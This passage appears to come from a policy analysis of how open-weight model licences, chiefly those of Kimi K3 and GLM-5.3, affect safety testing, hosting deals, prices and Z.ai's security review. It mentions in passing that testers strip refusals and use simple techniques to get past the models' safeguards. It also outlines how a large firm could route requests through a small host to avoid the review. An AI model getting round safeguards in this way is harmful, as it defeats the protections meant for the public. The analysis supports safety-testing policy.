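Only the developer is in the hosting business, and none of the others has an affiliate in it. The table covers only the size clauses, so a test marked as allowed might still break an acceptable-use policy.

| Tester | Llama 2 | Devstral 2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
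|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Allowed | Probably no rights | Allowed | Allowed |
| Government institute | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| Small security firm | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Researcher at the platform | No rights without Meta's permission | No rights | Allowed | Allowed |
| Model developer | Allowed | No rights | Internal tests allowed, but other commercial purposes need an agreement | Commercial purposes need a security review |

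Llama 2's clause applies to every use of the model. The platform researcher needs Meta's permission even to count how many criminal requests Llama 2 refuses. The researcher could accept the licence personally and run the tests at home, but not as part of the job. The developer had fewer than 700 million users in June 2023, so it can test Llama 2. But Meta's ban on using Llama 2 to improve other language models may stop the developer from using what it learns to strengthen its own model's safeguards.

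Devstral 2's licence excludes more of the testers. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) withholds all rights if the monthly revenue "of your company (or that of your employer)" is above $20 million. The university isn't a company, but it is an employer with revenue averaging $100 million a month. Read literally, the clause excludes the university's staff, though perhaps not a student whom it doesn't employ. Mistral may not have meant to exclude universities, since the clause refers to "consolidated" revenue, a term from company accounts. It is even less clear whether the clause excludes the government institute, because governments call their tax income revenue but don't earn it as a business does.

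The technology news site VentureBeat reads the clause as forbidding even internal use by large companies unless they get a commercial licence from Mistral. On that reading, the platform researcher could not test Devstral 2 even if the results stayed within the company.

The security firm can test all four models, but its clients may be unable to check the work. If it sells a report on Devstral 2 to a large bank, the bank has no right to run the model and repeat the tests.

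The platform researcher can test Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 freely because the platform does not sell access to models. If the platform bought a small hosting company, the platform's $30 billion of revenue would put the group over both thresholds. Even then, the researcher could use either model for non-commercial work.

### When a safety test has a commercial purpose

The K3 and GLM-5.3 licences do not define commercial purpose. This does not affect most academics and government testers, who do not run hosting businesses, but it matters a great deal to a large developer that wants to test a competitor's model.

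Kimi K3's licence exempts internal use, even for commercial purposes, as long as the developer keeps the model, its outputs and its capabilities from third parties. A team could therefore remove K3's refusals, run thousands of simulated attacks and report the results to its own managers without an agreement with Moonshot AI.

Publishing the results makes the exemption less certain. A statement that K3 completed 12 of 100 attacks contains nothing the model wrote, so the developer could argue that publishing it releases no outputs. The developer could not argue this about an appendix that prints K3's attack code, or about a private warning that includes the code and goes to the maintainers of hospital software. Sending the code is often the quickest way to show maintainers that a flaw is real, so a strict reading would affect one of the most useful things a tester can do.

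A test that is no longer internal needs an agreement only if its purpose is commercial. If a bank pays the developer to test K3, the purpose is clearly commercial. There is a good case that a free report warning the public about a danger is non-commercial, but a developer may also benefit from showing that a competitor's model is unsafe.

Fasano and colleagues reported that, in Anthropic's September test of GLM-5.3, the simple techniques that got past the model's safeguards failed against safeguarded Claude models, which Anthropic sells. The comparison helps anyone who wants to know whether better safeguards are possible, but it could also persuade customers to choose Claude.

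On one reading, a test is commercial only if its main purpose is commercial. MiniMax's M3 licence defines commercial use this way. Under that reading, a safety report written mainly to inform the public would be non-commercial even if it helped sales a little. On a stricter reading, "any commercial purpose" might include a secondary one. The K3 and GLM-5.3 licences do not make clear which reading applies. A developer may also have an agreement with the model's owner, or may have rented the model from a host instead of running the weights, so a published test is not evidence of a breach.

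The uncertainty extends to private tests of GLM-5.3, because the clause that Brand and Lambert quote has no exemption for internal use. For example, a cloud company with $50 billion in revenue might want to know whether GLM-5.3 could break into its data centres. It would not publish or sell anything, but it would be protecting a commercial business. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell the security team to wait for Z.ai's review, even though attackers would not wait.

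Moonshot and Z.ai could remove the problem by adding a sentence to each of their licences specifying that testing the model's safety and publishing the results is not a commercial purpose. They could still charge or review companies that sell access to their models.

### Research that firms drop or move

The wording of a clause shows which projects a company's lawyers could object to, but not how often they do. It would be good evidence of a loss if researchers at a large firm said that a licence had stopped a project or led them to choose another model. Published tests cannot provide this evidence, because they come from projects that went ahead.

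GLM-5.3's licence clause has not ended outside scrutiny of the model. CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute and the security firm Irregular all tested it, and none of them is a giant host of the kind the clause covers. Anthropic, a rival developer, also published results from its own tests.

Devstral 2's licence is more likely to have prevented research, because it excludes so many employers. The model has 123 billion parameters, and Willison (2025) reports that it scored 72.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. A researcher at a large company could switch to Devstral Small 2, which has 24 billion parameters and an Apache licence, but the results might not apply to the larger model. If Small 2 failed to write a working attack, Devstral 2 might still succeed.

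Losing a test matters most when nobody else could run it. Large developers have chips, engineers and unfiltered versions of their own models. A university can count how often GLM-5.3 refuses a request, but it would struggle to retrain a 753-billion-parameter model for several weeks. The licence clauses for K3 and GLM-5.3 therefore leave some of the best-equipped testers unsure whether they may test these models, although those companies also have a commercial interest in the results.

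### Who hosts Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Amazon already regularly hosted Chinese open-weight models before the new clauses. In February 2026 it added six of them to Bedrock, its service for renting models, including Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). It added GLM-5 in March (Amazon, *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The licences for these Kimi and GLM models did not require Amazon to negotiate with Moonshot or Z.ai.

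Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do require it to, and Amazon has added both. Bedrock began offering K3 on 21 September, and Amazon shares revenue with Moonshot based on customers' use of the model, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026). Alibaba's cloud service has a similar arrangement for K3.

Z.ai made its own deal with Amazon two weeks later. Eastmoney's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon 智谱打开海外收入分成通道* (2026) reported on 6 October that Amazon had added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock and would share revenue in the same way. Z.ai has signed a similar agreement with Alibaba's cloud service. Z.ai and Huawei, whose cloud service already offers the model, intend to make one too.

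Microsoft's customers got K3 through another firm, the hosting company Fireworks AI, which began offering it on Microsoft's Foundry platform three days after the weights came out, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Google was also in talks with Moonshot in August, but the reports of completed deals do not name it.

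Smaller companies host GLM-5.3 too. IntuitionLabs lists Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, and Featherless and Bitdeer AI also offer the model. Cloudflare lets the model take in a million tokens (pieces of text) at once, while Featherless allows 32,000, which might be too few for a cyberattack with hundreds of steps.

The new clauses may have delayed Amazon slightly:

| Model | What the licence required of Amazon | Release | Added to Bedrock | Wait |
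|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Possibly displaying the name | January 2026 | 10 February | Under six weeks |
| GLM-5 | Only the standard MIT notices | 11 February | 18 March | Five weeks |
| Kimi K3 | An agreement with Moonshot | 27 July (weights) | 21 September | Eight weeks |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's security review | 25 August (weights) | 6 October | Six weeks |

GLM-5.3 took only about a week longer to reach Bedrock than GLM-5, whose launch date is given in AWS's documentation. K3 took longer, but it is a huge model, and the US government was threatening to put its developer, Moonshot, on a trade blacklist that summer. Four models are too few to separate the effect of the licences from these other causes.

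The clearest change is that the developer gets paid. Amazon could host GLM-5 without paying Z.ai, but it shares its revenue from GLM-5.3 with Z.ai. Z.ai's clause did not directly require this payment, but it may have helped Z.ai get it, because a company that needs Z.ai's approval has to talk to Z.ai. Amazon might also have agreed to pay in return for technical help or early access to later models.

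### Effects on prices and downloads

A revenue share can make a model more expensive for its users. Most of K3's first hosts matched Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Willison. A user in the K3 discussion on Hugging Face argued that hosts would compete little on price because they needed Moonshot's permission.

The arithmetic partly supports this argument. If a host spends $9 to produce a million tokens of output and pays Moonshot nothing, it breaks even at a price of $9. If it has to give Moonshot 30% of its sales, it needs to charge at least $12.86, because 70% of $12.86 is $9. But the clause may not have caused the matching prices on the first day. New hosts often copy the developer's price until they know their own costs, and the hosts' terms with Moonshot are not public.

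Download figures are an even poorer guide to a licence's effect. On 1 September, *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026) compared four Chinese releases and described K3's downloads as "constrained by its custom license". The last column below divides Park's totals by the days since each release.

| Model | Licence | Downloads | Days since release | Downloads per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
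| DeepSeek V4-Flash | MIT | 4.65 million | 32 | 145,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Custom, $20 million threshold | 2.78 million | 36 | 77,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | 441,000 | 7 | 63,000 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Custom, $50 million threshold | 38,800 | 20 | 1,900 |

K3 had more downloads per day than GLM-5.3-Flash, even though K3 has a restrictive licence and is nearly nine times the size. Daily downloads of the two models with custom licences differ by a factor of about 40. Differences in quality, publicity and hardware costs must explain much of this variation. The download figures leave out everyone who uses a model through a host.

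The full GLM-5.3 had a slow first week compared with its MIT-licensed Flash version, but downloads later picked up. A later copy of Z.ai's model card shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, compared with 94,000 in the first eight days. Many users also get the model from other sources. By 2 September, people had downloaded one set of compressed copies about 75,000 times, according to noze. These copies need less memory, so they run on cheaper machines.

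### What Z.ai's security review can do

Z.ai's clause could reduce misuse if the review made large hosts add protections they would otherwise leave out. It is hard to judge whether this has happened, because the licence lets Z.ai decide what the review covers. A review might be a short questionnaire about passwords or a month of attempts to misuse the host's service. Z.ai could reasonably require a host to screen requests and monitor the model's work, as Z.ai says it does itself.

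Amazon is far above the $10 billion threshold, so it should have passed a review before it began selling access to GLM-5.3. Eastmoney's report of the deal describes the payments but does not mention a review. Amazon may have passed one privately, or Z.ai may have replaced the requirement with other terms in their contract, which it can do because it owns the model. The same goes for Alibaba. The deals therefore show that Z.ai was willing to let both companies host the model, but not that anyone checked their safeguards.

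Even a strict review would not cover smaller hosts or people who run the model themselves. Bitdeer, one such host, advertises GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, which is a legitimate use but depends on the same skills an attacker wants.

A large firm might also be able to offer the model without a security review. Z.ai's definition of Model as a Service excludes companies that only pass requests to a model hosted by another company. Suppose a cloud company with $50 billion in revenue adds GLM-5.3 to its catalogue but sends every request to a host with $100 million in revenue. The host is below the threshold, and the cloud company could argue that it never uses the weights. The model would reach as many customers as if the cloud company hosted it. Microsoft's platform offers K3 through Fireworks, which shows that such partnerships are practical, although K3's licence has a much lower threshold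 and doesn't require a security review.

The best reply is that a safeguard can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. Large hosts reach the most users, can run system-level safeguards, and can share information about attacks with the police and one another. Many people who would try a harmful request on a service they already use would not bother to find a less careful host, let alone set up a model of this size themselves.

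The strength of this reply depends on how many people switch to smaller hosts. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse GLM-5.3, and 600 of them start with a large host. If the review leads large hosts to block 80% of those 600, it stops 480 people. It still stops 360 if a quarter of the 480 then find a smaller host that lets them through, but only 120 if three-quarters do. The most skilled and determined people are the most likely to switch, so the remaining misuse could be more dangerous than one would expect from these numbers. Large hosts would probably also block some of the 480 without a review, so only the rest should be counted as the review's effect.

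The clause also hinders some defenders. Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model to a group of trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai also gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3. But once the weights were public, anyone could use them immediately except the largest hosting groups, which had to pass a review before any commercial use. Those groups have a great deal to defend, because hospitals, banks and governments depend on the computers they run.

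Z.ai could reduce this drawback by exempting internal security work, and it could make the review more credible by publishing its criteria and the names of the companies that pass. Customers would then know whether a host had met a real standard. Outside testers could send the same harmful requests to reviewed and unreviewed hosts and measure whether the reviewed ones blocked more.
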